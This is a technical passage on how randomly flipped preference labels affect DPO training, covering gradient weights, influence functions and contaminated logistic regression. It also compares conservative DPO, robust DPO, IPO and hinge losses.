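Liang and colleagues tested whether flipped pairs have higher losses than clean ones under DPO. They trained Llama-2-7B on TL;DR, a dataset of paired summaries of Reddit posts, and computed the loss of every training pair. A pair's gradient weight equals 1 − e^(−ℓ), where ℓ is its loss, so the pairs with the highest losses also have the highest weights. Flipped and clean pairs had similar loss distributions. Among the fifth of pairs with the highest losses, about 34% were flipped, compared with 60% under the paper's proposed loss.

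Their description of this measurement does not give the flip rate. The experiments used rates of 20% and 40%, and 20% is more plausible. At 20%, flipped pairs would be 1.7 times as common among the highest losses as in a random sample of the data. At 40%, they would be underrepresented, which would contradict the account above. At either rate, about two thirds of the most heavily weighted pairs had labels that nobody had deliberately reversed.

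Even a perfect model might not do much better than that, so the result may be stronger support for the claim that flipped pairs dominate than it looks. Suppose annotators choose the better summary 75% of the time, and an experimenter then reverses 20% of the labels at random. Out of 100 pairs, 35 end up with a label that favors the worse summary, 20 because the annotators chose wrongly and 15 because the experimenter reversed a correct label. A model that always recognized the better summary would disagree with all 35 labels, but only 43% of them would be deliberate flips. Whether wrong labels dominate depends partly on whether the annotators' misjudgments count as wrong.

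Luo and colleagues prove a general limit on detecting flipped labels. Given a pair's true margin d, a single label, and a 50% prior chance of a flip, the best possible guess about whether the label was flipped is wrong with probability 1/(1 + e^|d|), which is 27% at a margin of 1 and 5% at a margin of 3. Finding every flip in a dataset of n pairs requires margins on the order of log n, or about 11 for 60,000 pairs.

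Liang and colleagues also found that the gap between the two loss distributions narrowed from the first epoch to the second. Memorization would have this effect, but for the second measurement they used the model from the end of the first epoch as the reference policy. This reset every margin to zero, so the second set of losses reflects only what changed during the second epoch. The narrower gap therefore means that the second epoch separated the groups less than the first did, which is not evidence that the flipped pairs' margins, measured from the original reference, had started to rise.

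### When DPO can separate the two groups

Liang and colleagues also give a condition under which DPO is guaranteed to assign a flipped pair a higher loss than a clean one. Let P₁ and P₂ be the true probabilities of the correct labels on the clean and the flipped pair. At the optimum for noisy data, the model gives the clean pair's recorded label a probability of ε + (1 − 2ε)P₁, and the flipped pair's recorded label a probability of 1 − ε − (1 − 2ε)P₂. The difference is (1 − 2ε)(P₁ + P₂ − 1). A model that has not reached the optimum may be off by up to δ on each pair, and in the worst case the two errors bring the probabilities closer together. The order is therefore safe only if

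δ < (1 − 2ε)(P₁ + P₂ − 1)/2.

With 30% flips and true probabilities of 60%, the optimal model gives the two recorded labels 54% and 46%, so a model must be within 4 percentage points of the optimum on both pairs. Liang and colleagues consider this difficult for a model that has not converged. The margin grows to 18 points if the true probabilities are 95%, and to 36 points if the flip rate is also reduced to 10%.

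The 4-point condition is less strict than it sounds. A model at the start of training gives every label 50%, which is 4 points from both 54% and 46%. Whenever P₁ and P₂ are equal, the condition only requires the model to be closer to its optimum on both pairs than it was at the start. But when the preferences are this weak, a small error on either pair can violate it. The theorem also assumes an optimum that reflects the true flip probabilities, so it does not cover a model that has memorized particular labels.

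### Changes over a training run

If memorization does harm, extra epochs should help less, or even hurt, when some labels are flipped. The results of Liang and colleagues fit this prediction. They had GPT-4 compare the models' summaries with the preferred summaries in the TL;DR test set. With 20% of the training labels flipped, the win rate of Mistral-7B trained with DPO fell from 56.8% after the first epoch to 48.6% after the third. For Llama-2-7B it fell from 42.4% to 39.2%. Without added flips, Llama-2-7B improved from 49.0% to 53.6% between the first and second epochs, so repeated training on this dataset does not itself do harm. At a flip rate of 40%, most of the decline had occurred by the second epoch, and the third changed the win rates by less than 2 points. These results don't show whether the models were learning the flipped labels as their summaries got worse.

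Within a single epoch, flips mainly seem to slow the policy's movement away from the reference. In *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models*, Wu, Xie and colleagues (2024) trained GPT-2-large with DPO on movie reviews and scored the sentiment of its output. When they reversed 10% or 30% of the labels, the policy's divergence from the reference grew more slowly over one epoch, and its rewards were lower. Two effects discussed above would produce this. Opposing labels shorten the expected first gradient, to 80% of its full length at 10% flips and 40% at 30% flips, and flipped pairs limit how large the shared margin can become. Fitting the flipped labels one by one would require extra movement away from the reference, so the slower divergence suggests little of this happened in the first epoch. In a test with 40% flips, lowering β did not restore the performance achieved with clean labels.

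### Measurements on known flipped pairs

No published study appears to have tracked the margins or gradient norms of known flipped pairs through an ordinary DPO run. The closest evidence is the loss distributions reported by Liang and colleagues. Other measurements come from methods that modify DPO, so they are indirect evidence.

*PLC-DPO* gives each pair a flip score that rises as its margin falls relative to a running average. With 20% of labels reversed, the mean score was 0.473 for reversed pairs and 0.197 for the others, and a randomly chosen reversed pair scored higher than a randomly chosen unreversed pair 73% of the time. So reversed pairs tend to have lower margins, but the two groups overlap considerably. The method may exaggerate the difference, because it trains the model against labels it rates as likely reversed, which lowers those pairs' margins further. But the 73% figure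 hardly changed when Cho and colleagues extended the initial phase of ordinary DPO from 7% to 30% of training.

Qu and colleagues trained a small network to weight each pair according to the implicit rewards of its two responses. After one epoch with Llama-2-7B, the mean weights were as follows.

| Flip rate | Summarization, unflipped | Summarization, flipped | Dialogue, unflipped | Dialogue, flipped |
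|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.72 | 0.33 | 0.54 | 0.39 |
| 30% | 0.69 | 0.39 | 0.54 | 0.40 |
| 40% | 0.56 | 0.41 | 0.52 | 0.50 |

The network separated clean and flipped pairs less well as the flip rate rose, and in dialogue at 40% it barely separated them. This would be expected if the clean majority drives the separation, because the net effect of the clean pairs shrinks as flips become more common.

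One result fits the account less well. Cho, Kim and Kim followed 2,000 pairs through one epoch with 20% of labels flipped. Their method moves the parameters slightly in the direction that lowers a batch's average margin fastest, then gives less weight to the pairs whose margins drop most. By the end of the epoch, flipped pairs made up 30.1% of the lowest-weighted fifth and 16.9% of the highest-weighted fifth, so their margins tended to drop more than those of clean pairs. If flipped pairs were just clean pairs with v reversed, a change that lowered the clean margins would raise the flipped ones.

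Gradient length may explain this. In a separate check, the estimated drop in a pair's margin correlated closely with the length of its margin gradient (rank correlation 0.91). Each pair is also included in its own batch's average, so a pair with a long gradient shifts the test direction towards its own gradient. If so, the flipped pairs had somewhat longer gradients than the clean ones, and under DPO they would contribute more to the update than their scalar weights alone suggest.

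## From gradient weight to influence on the trained policy

A gradient weight scales a pair's contribution to the gradient at one point in training. A pair with a weight near 1 may barely affect the finished policy if many other pairs constrain the parameters, but may affect it greatly otherwise. Robust statistics, the study of how far estimates move when some data is wrong, measures this effect with the influence function.

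### Bounded and redescending influence

Frank Hampel developed the influence function in 1968 and 1974. It measures how an estimate changes when a small fraction ε of a clean dataset is replaced with contaminated data and the model is fitted again. Its value is the change in the estimate divided by ε, in the limit as ε goes to zero.

Suppose that many measurements of a length average 10 meters, and that typing errors turn 1% of them into 1,000. The mean rises by 9.9 meters. If the errors produce 10,000 instead, it rises by 99.9 meters. A wrong value's influence on the mean has no limit. Huber's estimator has bounded influence because it counts each deviation in full up to a cutoff and treats anything larger as if it were at the cutoff, so both errors shift the estimate by the same small amount. Under a redescending estimator, such as John Tukey's biweight, influence rises with the deviation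 and then falls back to zero, so neither error has any effect.

Hampel (2001) explains in *Robust statistics* that bounded influence is almost enough for robustness when the task is to estimate a single quantity. But Huber's estimator still gives distant errors their maximum influence, and it typically loses 10 to 20 percent of the data's information when outliers are present. Redescending estimators avoid that loss, but they can have several solutions, so they need a reliable starting value, especially when there are many parameters.

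In regression, capping the residual doesn't bound an observation's influence if its features can be arbitrarily large, because the residual is multiplied by the features. Statisticians call observations with extreme features leverage points. Similarly, DPO's scalar weight levels off at 1, much like the capped residual in Huber's estimator, but it multiplies the vector v, the gradient difference between the two responses.

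### The influence function of DPO

Let θ* be the parameters that minimize the average DPO loss on clean data. Now let a fraction ε of the data consist of flipped pairs. At the new optimum, the average gradient is zero:

(1 − ε) E_clean[∇ℓ] + ε E_flipped[∇ℓ] = 0.

Differentiate this equation with respect to ε, then set ε to zero. The clean average gradient is zero at θ*, which leaves

H · dθ/dε + E_flipped[∇ℓ] = 0.

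H is the Hessian of the clean loss, the matrix of its second derivatives, and it measures how sharply the average loss curves around θ*. For a single kind of flipped pair, with m and v defined by the correct order of the responses, the gradient is βσ(m)v. The influence function is therefore

dθ/dε = −βσ(m) H⁻¹v.

The gradient weight σ(m) is only one of three factors that determine how much a mislabeled pair affects the trained policy. The vector v sets the gradient's direction and, together with σ(m), its size, and H⁻¹ converts the gradient into a change in the parameters. The same gradient moves the parameters much further where the clean loss is nearly flat than where it is steeply curved, because steep curvature lets the clean pairs' gradient cancel the mislabeled pair's after only a small change.

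A change in the parameters matters only if it changes what the policy prefers. To first order, a pair's influence on the margin of another pair j is −β²σ(m) vⱼᵀH⁻¹v. This can be close to zero even when the parameters move far, if they move in a direction that does not affect pair j's margin.

When labels are flipped at random, the gradient weights drop out of the influence formula. Reversing a label adds βv to a pair's gradient, whatever the pair's margin, and the clean gradients average to zero at θ*. The flipped copies of the data therefore have an average gradient of βE[v], and the influence is −βH⁻¹E[v]. The damage from random flips depends on the curvature and the vectors v.

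### The result of Fujisawa and colleagues

Fujisawa and colleagues derive this influence function and ask what happens to it under extreme disagreement. They call a loss redescending if a flipped pair's influence goes to zero as the implicit reward of the response recorded as worse grows without limit. DPO's influence is bounded, they conclude, but not redescending, because the weight of such a pair approaches 1 rather than 0. (They propose a loss called Hölder-DPO to satisfy the condition.)

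The result depends on two main assumptions. First, the Hessian is positive definite, meaning that the clean loss curves upward in every direction, so H⁻¹ exists. Second, the gradients of the policy's log-probabilities have length at most C and change at a limited rate. The length of v is then at most 2C, which rules out leverage points of unlimited size. In a language model, C has to cover entire responses, whose log-probabilities are sums over tokens, so the bound may be far above the length of a typical v.

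The written proof is incomplete because it shows only that the limiting influence is at most 2C/L′, where L′ is a lower bound on the curvature, and this does not rule out a limit of zero. The conclusion also requires that v does not vanish as the disagreement grows and, if there are many flipped pairs, that their vectors do not cancel. For a log-linear policy, whose responses have fixed features, v is constant, so a single flipped pair satisfies the condition whenever its two responses have different features. In a neural network, a response with very low probability under the model usually keeps a substantial gradient. The conclusion is therefore probably right for most pairs.

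As with every loss that is convex in the margin, the DPO weight on a pair cannot fall as the model's disagreement with the label grows, because the slope of a convex function never decreases. A redescending loss, which reduces the weight on pairs with large disagreement, therefore cannot be convex.

Fujisawa and colleagues say that a truly robust method should learn the same parameters even under severe label noise. Redescending influence is a much weaker condition because it only concerns pairs with extreme margins. Many flipped pairs have moderate margins, and a redescending loss may still give them considerable weight. The theorem also does not establish how large DPO's influence is, so it could be negligible even if it is non-zero, or very large even if it is bounded.

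### Why a bounded weight can have a large effect

The worked example below, which is not a published result, uses the pooled model to show how large the influence can become. It assumes that the clean labels vary by chance, as in the Bradley–Terry model, because the shared margin would have no finite optimum if they were perfectly consistent. If a fraction σ(M) of the clean labels favor the better response, the optimal margin for the clean data is M.

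Measured along the margin, the curvature of the clean loss is σ(M)σ(−M). Each added flipped pair pushes M down with weight σ(M). Dividing the push by the curvature gives the influence on the shared margin:

dM/dε = −σ(M)/[σ(M)σ(−M)] = −1/σ(−M) = −(1 + e^M).

| Clean margin M | Weight of a flipped pair | Curvature of the clean loss | Rate of change of M | Actual change when 1% of the data is flipped pairs |
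|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.197 | −3.7 | −0.04 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.105 | −8.4 | −0.08 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.045 | −21 | −0.19 |
| 4 | 0.98 | 0.018 | −56 | −0.45 |
| 6 | 0.998 | 0.002 | −404 | −1.63 |

The rate grows 15-fold between M = 1 and M = 4. The flipped pair's weight rises by only about a third, and the rest of the growth comes from the curvature, which falls by a factor of 11. At a large margin, the clean pairs have almost no weight, and a small drop in M barely increases it. The margin therefore has to fall a long way before the clean pairs' gradient balances that of the flipped pairs.

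This is consistent with the finding that DPO's influence is bounded. Fujisawa and colleagues hold the clean data, and therefore the Hessian, fixed while one flipped pair becomes more extreme. In the pooled model, the clean margin and the disagreement grow together, so the curvature shrinks as the flipped pair's gradient weight approaches its limit. The influence is finite for any given M, but no single bound holds for every clean dataset.

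A margin change of −0.45 lowers the probability that the model gives to the correct label only from 98.2% to 97.2%, but it can change the probabilities of the responses themselves much more. At β = 0.1, the policy's log-ratio gap (the margin divided by β) shrinks by about 4.5, which reduces the odds of the better response over the worse one by a factor of about 86.

The last column of the table also shows where the linear approximation fails. At M = 6, the rate predicts that 1% contamination will lower the margin by 4.04, but the actual fall is 1.63. The error grows with contamination. If flipped pairs make up 20% of the data and M starts at 4, the linear formula predicts a margin of −7.1, a confident preference for the wrong response, but the true optimum is +1.3. As the margin falls, the clean pairs regain their weight and the curvature recovers. The influence function does not capture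 this because it describes only the first small step. Hampel puts the share of gross errors in routine scientific data at 1 to 10 percent, and preference datasets may well exceed that.

### How random flips shrink the optimum

When labels are flipped at random, at any flip rate ε, the model at the DPO optimum learns exactly the noisy probability P + (1 − 2P)ε instead of the true probability P. Liang and colleagues show that the error is 2ε|P − 1/2|, so it is zero for a tie and largest for clear preferences. The model still ranks the two responses correctly at any flip rate below one half, but the strength of its preference shrinks unevenly, as the values for a flip rate of 20% show.

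| True probability P | Learned probability | Margin with clean labels | Margin with 20% flips | Share of margin kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.560 | 0.41 | 0.24 | 59% |
| 0.75 | 0.650 | 1.10 | 0.62 | 56% |
| 0.90 | 0.740 | 2.20 | 1.05 | 48% |
| 0.99 | 0.794 | 4.60 | 1.35 | 29% |
| 0.999 | 0.799 | 6.91 | 1.38 | 20% |

At this flip rate, no learned margin can exceed 1.39, the pooled model's balance point. The margins at P = 0.9 and P = 0.99 are 2.4 apart with clean labels but only 0.3 apart with flips. The policy still prefers a correct answer to a wrong one, but only slightly more strongly than it prefers a good summary to a mediocre one.

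The policy's movement equals the margin divided by β, so losing part of the margin has the same effect as training on clean labels with a larger β. At β = 0.1, flipping 20% of the labels is equivalent to raising β to about 0.17 for the weakest preferences in the table and to about 0.34 at P = 0.99. The flips therefore keep the policy closer to the reference than its developers intended. No single smaller β can compensate exactly, because each preference strength would need a different correction.

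The formula assumes unlimited data and a policy flexible enough to fit every pair's probability separately. It describes the policy that minimizes the loss, which a real training run may not reach.

### Contaminated logistic regression

Ordinary logistic regression behaves similarly. In *The Breakdown Behavior of the Maximum Likelihood Estimator in the Logistic Regression Model*, Croux, Flandre and Haesbroeck (2002) prove that adding outliers to a dataset can never drive the coefficients to infinity, whereas one outlier can do so in linear regression. But in a logistic regression with k explanatory variables, adding 2k badly placed observations can push all the slopes arbitrarily close to zero, however large the original dataset is.

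The proof compares a model's total loss with that of a model whose coefficients are all zero. The zero model gives every outcome a probability of one half, so its loss is log 2 per observation. The proof then adds two observations far out along each variable, with opposite outcomes. Any model with sizable slopes is confidently wrong about at least one of them, and if they are far enough out, the loss on that one observation exceeds the zero model's total. The best fit must therefore have tiny slopes. This happens because the loss on confident mistakes is unbounded, as it is in DPO.

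Croux and colleagues showed the effect in 39 measurements of whether blood vessels in the skin constricted after a person breathed in. When they added one observation with the wrong outcome and moved it further and further out, the slopes fell from 5.2 and 4.6 towards zero, and the share of correctly classified observations approached 50%, no better than guessing. An equally distant observation with the right outcome had almost no effect.

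Label errors can cause bias even when no features are extreme. In *Robust Inference with Binary Data*, Victoria-Feser (2002) simulated small datasets and reversed randomly chosen outcomes. In some settings, reversing one outcome in a sample of 100 was enough to bias the standard estimates. With different true coefficients, the estimates stayed almost unbiased with up to 5% of outcomes reversed, so the flip rate alone is a poor guide to the size of the bias.

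Shrinkage can also hide real effects. Chi and Scott (2011) call it "implosion" breakdown in *Robust Parametric Classification and Variable Selection by a Minimum Distance Criterion*. They combined one relevant variable with 999 irrelevant ones and used a penalty that sets weak coefficients to zero. As they added outliers, the relevant coefficient shrank until it was hard to distinguish from noise. The pooled model cannot show this problem because it has only one direction to learn. In a model with many features, a weak but correct preference could shrink until random variation in the data outweighs it, and the model might then no longer rank those responses correctly.

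Shrinkage is also hard to notice. Croux and colleagues point out that when logistic coefficients explode, their standard errors explode too, which serves as a warning, but there is no such warning when the coefficients shrink to zero. In Victoria-Feser's simulations, contamination generally made the standard errors smaller, so the biased estimates looked more precise.

The comparison with DPO has limits. The worst outliers in these proofs can lie arbitrarily far out, whereas a labeling mistake changes only the sign of v, not its length. If v has a maximum length, as Fujisawa and colleagues assume, a handful of flipped pairs cannot erase everything the model learns from a large dataset. Deliberate flips can also cause the opposite of shrinkage. Logistic regression has a finite solution only if the two outcomes overlap, meaning that no set of coefficients classifies every observation correctly.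 An attacker who reversed exactly the labels that contradict the model's ranking would remove the overlap, and the margins would then grow without limit.

### Where the analysis stops for neural networks

The derivation assumes that training reaches an optimum with positive curvature in every direction. For a log-linear policy, the Hessian of a pair's loss is β²σ(m)σ(−m)vvᵀ, which is never negative. A neural network adds another term:

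∇²ℓ = β²σ(m)σ(−m)vvᵀ − βσ(−m)∇v.

Here ∇v, the matrix of derivatives of v, can add positive or negative curvature to the loss. As the model fits the clean pairs, both terms shrink in proportion to σ(−m), so the extra term does not become negligible relative to the other. The loss is therefore not convex in the parameters and can have many optima. A small change in the data may lead training to a different optimum, which a derivative taken at the old one cannot predict.

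Even for log-linear policies, the curvature can fall to zero. Yang and colleagues point out that this happens when the parameters move off indefinitely in a direction that separates the preferred responses from the others. They avoid the problem by assuming that training stays within a fixed distance of the reference parameters. Their guarantees cover versions of DPO that remove or down-weight the pairs whose flips would shift the gradient most. If the remaining errors and the defense itself shift the average gradient by at most Δ, and the curvature is at least μ, then after T steps of size η the parameters differ from those of clean training by at most

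Δ(1 − (1 − ημ)^T)/μ.

The formula shows why early stopping matters. After many steps, the bound approaches Δ/μ, which is very large when curvature is low, as in the influence function. After a few steps, it is approximately ηTΔ, the sum of the pushes so far, which does not depend on the curvature. A flipped pair's effect therefore follows its gradient weight more closely when training is shorter.

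Suppose a pooled model at its clean optimum continues training on data with a few flipped pairs, and each step moves the margin by 0.01 per unit of net weight. After 1,000 steps, the margin has covered about 86% of the distance to its new optimum if M was 1, but 16% if M was 4. The influence at M = 4 is 15 times the influence at M = 1 when training reaches the new optimum, but less than 3 times after 1,000 steps. Preference training often lasts only one to three epochs, so influence functions may greatly overstate the effect of flipped pairs on confident models.

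Flat directions are a more basic problem. Large networks can have far more parameters than there are preference pairs, so many directions have almost no curvature and H has no usable inverse. A network memorizes a flipped label by moving in such a direction. In the version of the pooled model that gives each pair a private direction, moving along a flipped pair's private direction changes no other pair's margin. No clean pair limits this movement, so the influence on the parameters in that direction is infinite. The flipped pair's push along the shared direction moves the parameters less but does more harm, because it changes every clean pair's margin.

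A common remedy is to add a penalty of (λ/2)‖θ − θ_ref‖² for moving away from the reference parameters, which adds λ to the curvature in every direction. In the bounds of Yang and colleagues, this raises the denominator from μ to μ + λ. However, the penalty can also shift the gradient by up to λR, where R is the largest distance training may move from the reference. With the penalty, the size of the influence in flat directions depends mainly on λ, which the developer chooses. Yang and colleagues tried their methods on small nonlinear policies but left guarantees beyond the log-linear case as an open problem.

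## Losses that shift or cap the weight on disagreement

Several alternatives to the DPO loss change how a pair's gradient weight depends on its margin. Conservative DPO lowers every weight by a constant, and robust DPO raises every weight by a constant. IPO makes the weight rise linearly and without limit as disagreement grows, and the hinge loss gives every disagreement the same weight. The table compares them for c = 0.1, where c is the flip rate the developer assumes and ε is the true flip rate.

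| Loss | Weight w(m) | m = −4 | m = 0 | m = 4 | Limit under extreme disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | σ(−m) | 0.982 | 0.5 | 0.018 | 1 |
| Conservative DPO | σ(−m) − c | 0.882 | 0.4 | −0.082 | 1 − c = 0.9 |
| Robust DPO | σ(−m) + c/(1 − 2c) | 1.107 | 0.625 | 0.143 | (1 − c)/(1 − 2c) = 1.125 |
| IPO | 1 − 2m | 9 | 1 | −7 | none |
| Hinge | 1 if m < 1, otherwise 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Multiplying a whole loss by a constant only rescales the learning rate under plain gradient descent, so the relevant quantity is the ratio of each weight to its value at m = 0. At m = −4, a flipped pair's weight is 2.0 times that value under DPO, 2.2 times under conservative DPO, 1.8 times under robust DPO and 9 times under IPO, but is unchanged under the hinge loss.

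### Conservative DPO

Eric Mitchell, one of the inventors of DPO, proposed conservative DPO in 2023. It applies label smoothing, a technique from classification, to preference pairs. Each recorded label counts as correct with probability 1 − c and as reversed with probability c:

ℓ_c(m) = −(1 − c) log σ(m) − c log σ(−m).

Differentiating, and replacing σ(m) with 1 − σ(−m), gives the weight:

w(m) = (1 − c)σ(−m) − cσ(m) = σ(−m) − c.

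The weight approaches 1 − c under extreme disagreement. It is zero at m = log((1 − c)/c), or about 2.2 for c = 0.1, and negative above that, so training shrinks larger margins.

Conservative DPO limits memorization. Under standard DPO, a network that fits labels one by one can raise every recorded margin indefinitely. Conservative DPO with c = 0.1 stops each margin at 2.2, so the model is at most 90% confident in a flipped label it has memorized.

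Conservative DPO does not correct the bias that flips cause in the shared margin. Reversing a label adds m to the DPO loss, so the conservative loss on clean data, ℓ_c(m) = ℓ(m) + cm, equals the expected loss of ordinary DPO when a fraction c of the labels are flipped. If the data already contains flips at rate ε, the two rates combine to ε + c − 2εc. When both are 10%, the combined rate is 18%, and the balance point of the pooled model drops from 2.2 to 1.5. Conservative DPO also subtracts c from every pair's weight, which takes proportionally more from the clean pairs because their weights are smaller. At a pooled margin of 1, a flipped pair has 2.7 times the weight of a clean pair under DPO and 3.7 times under conservative DPO with c = 10%.

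*Provably Robust DPO* (Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan, 2024) derives the same loss as an upper bound. If labels flip at rate c, the exact negative log-likelihood of a recorded label is −log[(1 − c)σ(m) + cσ(−m)]. Averaging the two logarithms, instead of taking the logarithm of the average, gives ℓ_c, which is never smaller than this exact loss. The exact loss is not convex, and because it cannot exceed −log c, its weight falls back towards zero under extreme disagreement. At m = −4 its weight is 0.12, compared with 0.88 for the upper bound.

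Published formulas for conservative DPO differ in sign. Fujisawa and colleagues print a minus sign between the two losses, which makes the formula robust DPO without the division by 1 − 2c. Chowdhury and colleagues add the two losses, as does the code in the PyTorch documentation. The weight tends to 1 − c with either sign, so the misprint doesn't affect the conclusion of Fujisawa and colleagues that conservative DPO has bounded but not redescending influence.

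### Robust DPO

Chowdhury and colleagues subtract the loss on the reversed label and rescale the result:

ℓ_r(m) = [(1 − c)ℓ(m) − cℓ(−m)]/(1 − 2c) = ℓ(m) − am, where a = c/(1 − 2c).

Robust DPO gives each pair the weight σ(−m) + a, where a is 0.125 for c = 0.1, 0.33 for c = 0.2 and 2 for c = 0.4. A flipped pair at m = −4 therefore gets more weight than under DPO, and Chowdhury and colleagues acknowledge that robust DPO makes larger updates in the wrong direction on such pairs.

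Yet if labels really do flip at rate c, the loss is unbiased. Its average over the flips is the DPO loss on the correct label:

(1 − c)ℓ_r(m) + cℓ_r(−m) = ℓ(m) + cm − a(1 − 2c)m = ℓ(m).

Both statements hold because the clean pairs gain the same constant a, and there are more of them. The next table shows the total weights in the pooled model at M = 4, with ε and c both at 10%. A negative number means the group pulls M down.

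| Loss | Clean pairs' push on M | Flipped pairs' push on M | Net push |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | +0.016 | −0.098 | −0.082 |
| Conservative DPO | −0.074 | −0.088 | −0.162 |
| Robust DPO | +0.129 | −0.111 | +0.018 |
| DPO without any flips | +0.018 | none | +0.018 |

Robust DPO raises a flipped pair's weight by 13% and makes a clean pair's weight eight times as large. The flipped pairs' share of the total weight falls from 86% to 46%, and the net gradient matches that of clean data. The limit on the weight under extreme disagreement is thus a poor guide to how a loss handles random flips, since robust DPO removes the bias that conservative DPO adds to, despite its higher limit.

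The robust loss equals the clean DPO loss on average, but its value for a single label can be far from that average. At a flip rate of 10%, a pair with a correct margin of 4 has a robust loss of −0.48 if the label is correct and 4.52 if it is flipped, which average to the clean loss of 0.018. For log-linear policies, Chowdhury and colleagues bound the error in the parameters by a term proportional to √(d/n)/(1 − 2ε), where d is the number of parameters and n the number of pairs. Reaching a given accuracy then takes about 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many pairs as with clean labels, which is 1.6 times at a flip rate of 10%, 2.8 times at 20% and 25 times at 40%. For neural networks, their bound includes a term that more data does not remove.

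A larger problem is that the loss has no lower bound. As m grows, ℓ(m) approaches zero but −am keeps falling, so ℓ_r is about −1.25 at a margin of 10 and −12.5 at 100 (for c = 0.1). Unbiasedness does not prevent this, because it holds on average over many possible sets of flips for a fixed model, whereas training adjusts the model to the single set of labels in the dataset. A network that can fit pairs individually can push every recorded margin towards infinity, including those of flipped pairs. A memorized pair's weight shrinks to zero under DPO but never drops below a under robust DPO. At c = 0.4, all weights lie between 2 and 3, close to the constant weight that produced gibberish in the unlikelihood experiment of *Direct Preference Optimization*. Chowdhury and colleagues avoid the problem in their proofs by assuming that the parameters and the network's outputs stay within fixed limits,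 but in practice early stopping has to keep them there.

Overestimating the flip rate c removes the lower bound even without memorization. Suppose annotators prefer the better response 90% of the time and 10% of labels then flip, so 82% of the recorded labels favor it. Robust DPO fits the corrected probability (0.82 − c)/(1 − 2c). With c = 0.1 this is the true 90%, but with c = 0.2 it is 103%, which no margin can produce, so the margin keeps growing. Underestimating c is safer because it only leaves part of the bias in place. The theory assumes c is known, and Chowdhury and colleagues suggest choosing it by cross-validation.

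The two methods are easy to confuse in software. In an older version of Hugging Face's *TRL documentation*, a single setting, label_smoothing, sets c for both, so the same number lowers or raises every weight depending on which loss the developer selects. The newer *DPO Trainer* page lists the setting only for robust DPO and an unrelated loss called EXO.

### IPO

*A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) proposed identity preference optimization (IPO) to deal with overconfidence rather than flipped labels. Most datasets record a single label per pair, so a response that people would prefer only 80% of the time can win 100% of the time in the data. DPO's loss on that pair is then minimized by an infinite margin, whatever the value of β. In a toy problem with three possible responses, DPO moved all the probability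 to the winning response at every regularization strength tested, whereas IPO stayed near the reference policy when regularization was strong.

IPO instead gives every pair a finite target. With Δ for the log-ratio gap and τ in the role of β, the loss is

τ(Δ − 1/(2τ))² = (m − 1/2)²/τ, where m = τΔ.

Without the constant factor 1/τ, IPO's weight is w(m) = 1 − 2m, which is zero at the target of m = 1/2 and grows without limit as m falls. Chowdhury and colleagues restate the loss as (m − 1/2)², which differs only by that constant. Fujisawa and colleagues print a version with a sigmoid around Δ, which would make the weight fall to zero under extreme disagreement. However, they list IPO's influence as unbounded, which is correct for the original loss.

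IPO seldom drives a flipped pair to m = −4, where it would have nine times its starting weight. If the model reaches the target on every correct preference, flipped pairs have a margin of −1/2 and twice their starting weight, which is also the most that DPO's weight can grow. A flipped pair reaches −4 only if its margin responds much more strongly to the shared parameters than a typical pair's does, for example because its v is eight times as long. Such pairs are leverage points, and IPO is as sensitive to them as least-squares regression is.

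Random flips do less harm to IPO than the unbounded weight suggests. The expected loss is

(1 − ε)(m − 1/2)² + ε(m + 1/2)² = m² − (1 − 2ε)m + 1/4.

Substituting m = τΔ shows that training on noisy labels with τ multiplied by 1 − 2ε gives the clean loss at the original τ, apart from constants that do not affect the optimum. So on average, random flips only strengthen the regularization. If the policy can fit each pair separately, a flip rate of 20% leaves every preference with 60% of its margin under IPO, whereas under DPO the share ranges from 59% for weak preferences to 20% for strong ones. A developer who tunes τ against clean test data would correct for the flips without knowing their rate. The correction by Chowdhury and colleagues has the same effect when applied to IPO. It moves the target from 1/2 to 1/(2(1 − 2c)), and the loss remains bounded below.

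### The hinge loss

The hinge loss penalizes a pair only while its margin is below a threshold:

ℓ(m) = max(0, 1 − m).

The hinge loss has a weight of 1 below m = 1 and 0 above it. Its use in preference training comes from sequence likelihood calibration (SLiC), which combines it with a separate regularization loss. Hugging Face credits the version that measures probabilities against the reference policy to a later method, statistical rejection sampling optimization. In that version, m = 1 corresponds to a log-ratio gap of 1/β. The PyTorch documentation compares SLiC to a support vector machine, a classifier that also ignores examples it already separates by a large enough margin.

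In the pooled model, every pair has weight 1 until M reaches 1, so the net push is a constant 1 − 2ε. Above 1, the clean pairs have no weight and the flipped pairs push M back down. The margin therefore settles at exactly 1 for any flip rate between 0 and one half. However, the margin no longer reflects the strength of a preference. If annotators prefer one response 60% of the time in one pair and 99% of the time in another, both pairs end up with a margin of 1.

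In a real dataset, some pairs will overshoot the threshold because the model fits them with the same parameters as harder pairs. Among these pairs, the flipped ones then get all of the weight, whereas DPO would still give the clean ones a little.

### Why no convex loss can redescend

All of these losses are convex in the margin. Tang, Guo and colleagues treat DPO, IPO and SLiC as one family, generalized preference optimization, in which each convex function defines a loss. Conservative and robust DPO only add a term linear in the margin to the DPO loss, which leaves its curvature unchanged.

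Recall that a redescending loss cannot be convex, because the slope of a convex function never decreases. In symbols, if the loss is decreasing at some margin m₀, then for every m below m₀,

ℓ′(m) ≤ ℓ′(m₀), and therefore w(m) ≥ w(m₀) > 0.

(At the corner of the hinge loss, the same argument works with one-sided slopes.)

Setting m₀ = 0 gives a more practical version. Any useful loss has a positive weight at the start of training, and a convex one must give the most extreme disagreements at least that much weight. A convex loss therefore emphasizes disagreement least when it weights all pairs equally, as the linear loss −m does. Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences*, list this "unhinged" loss among the symmetric losses, whose values at m and −m add up to a constant K. Random flips change the expected value of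 a symmetric loss to (1 − 2ε)ℓ(m) + εK, which has the same minimizer as the clean loss. But the unhinged loss has no minimum, since its weight never falls. Every other symmetric loss is non-convex, because symmetry requires equal slopes at m and −m, and a convex loss, whose slope never decreases, can meet that condition only if its slope is constant.

### Long and Servedio's theorem

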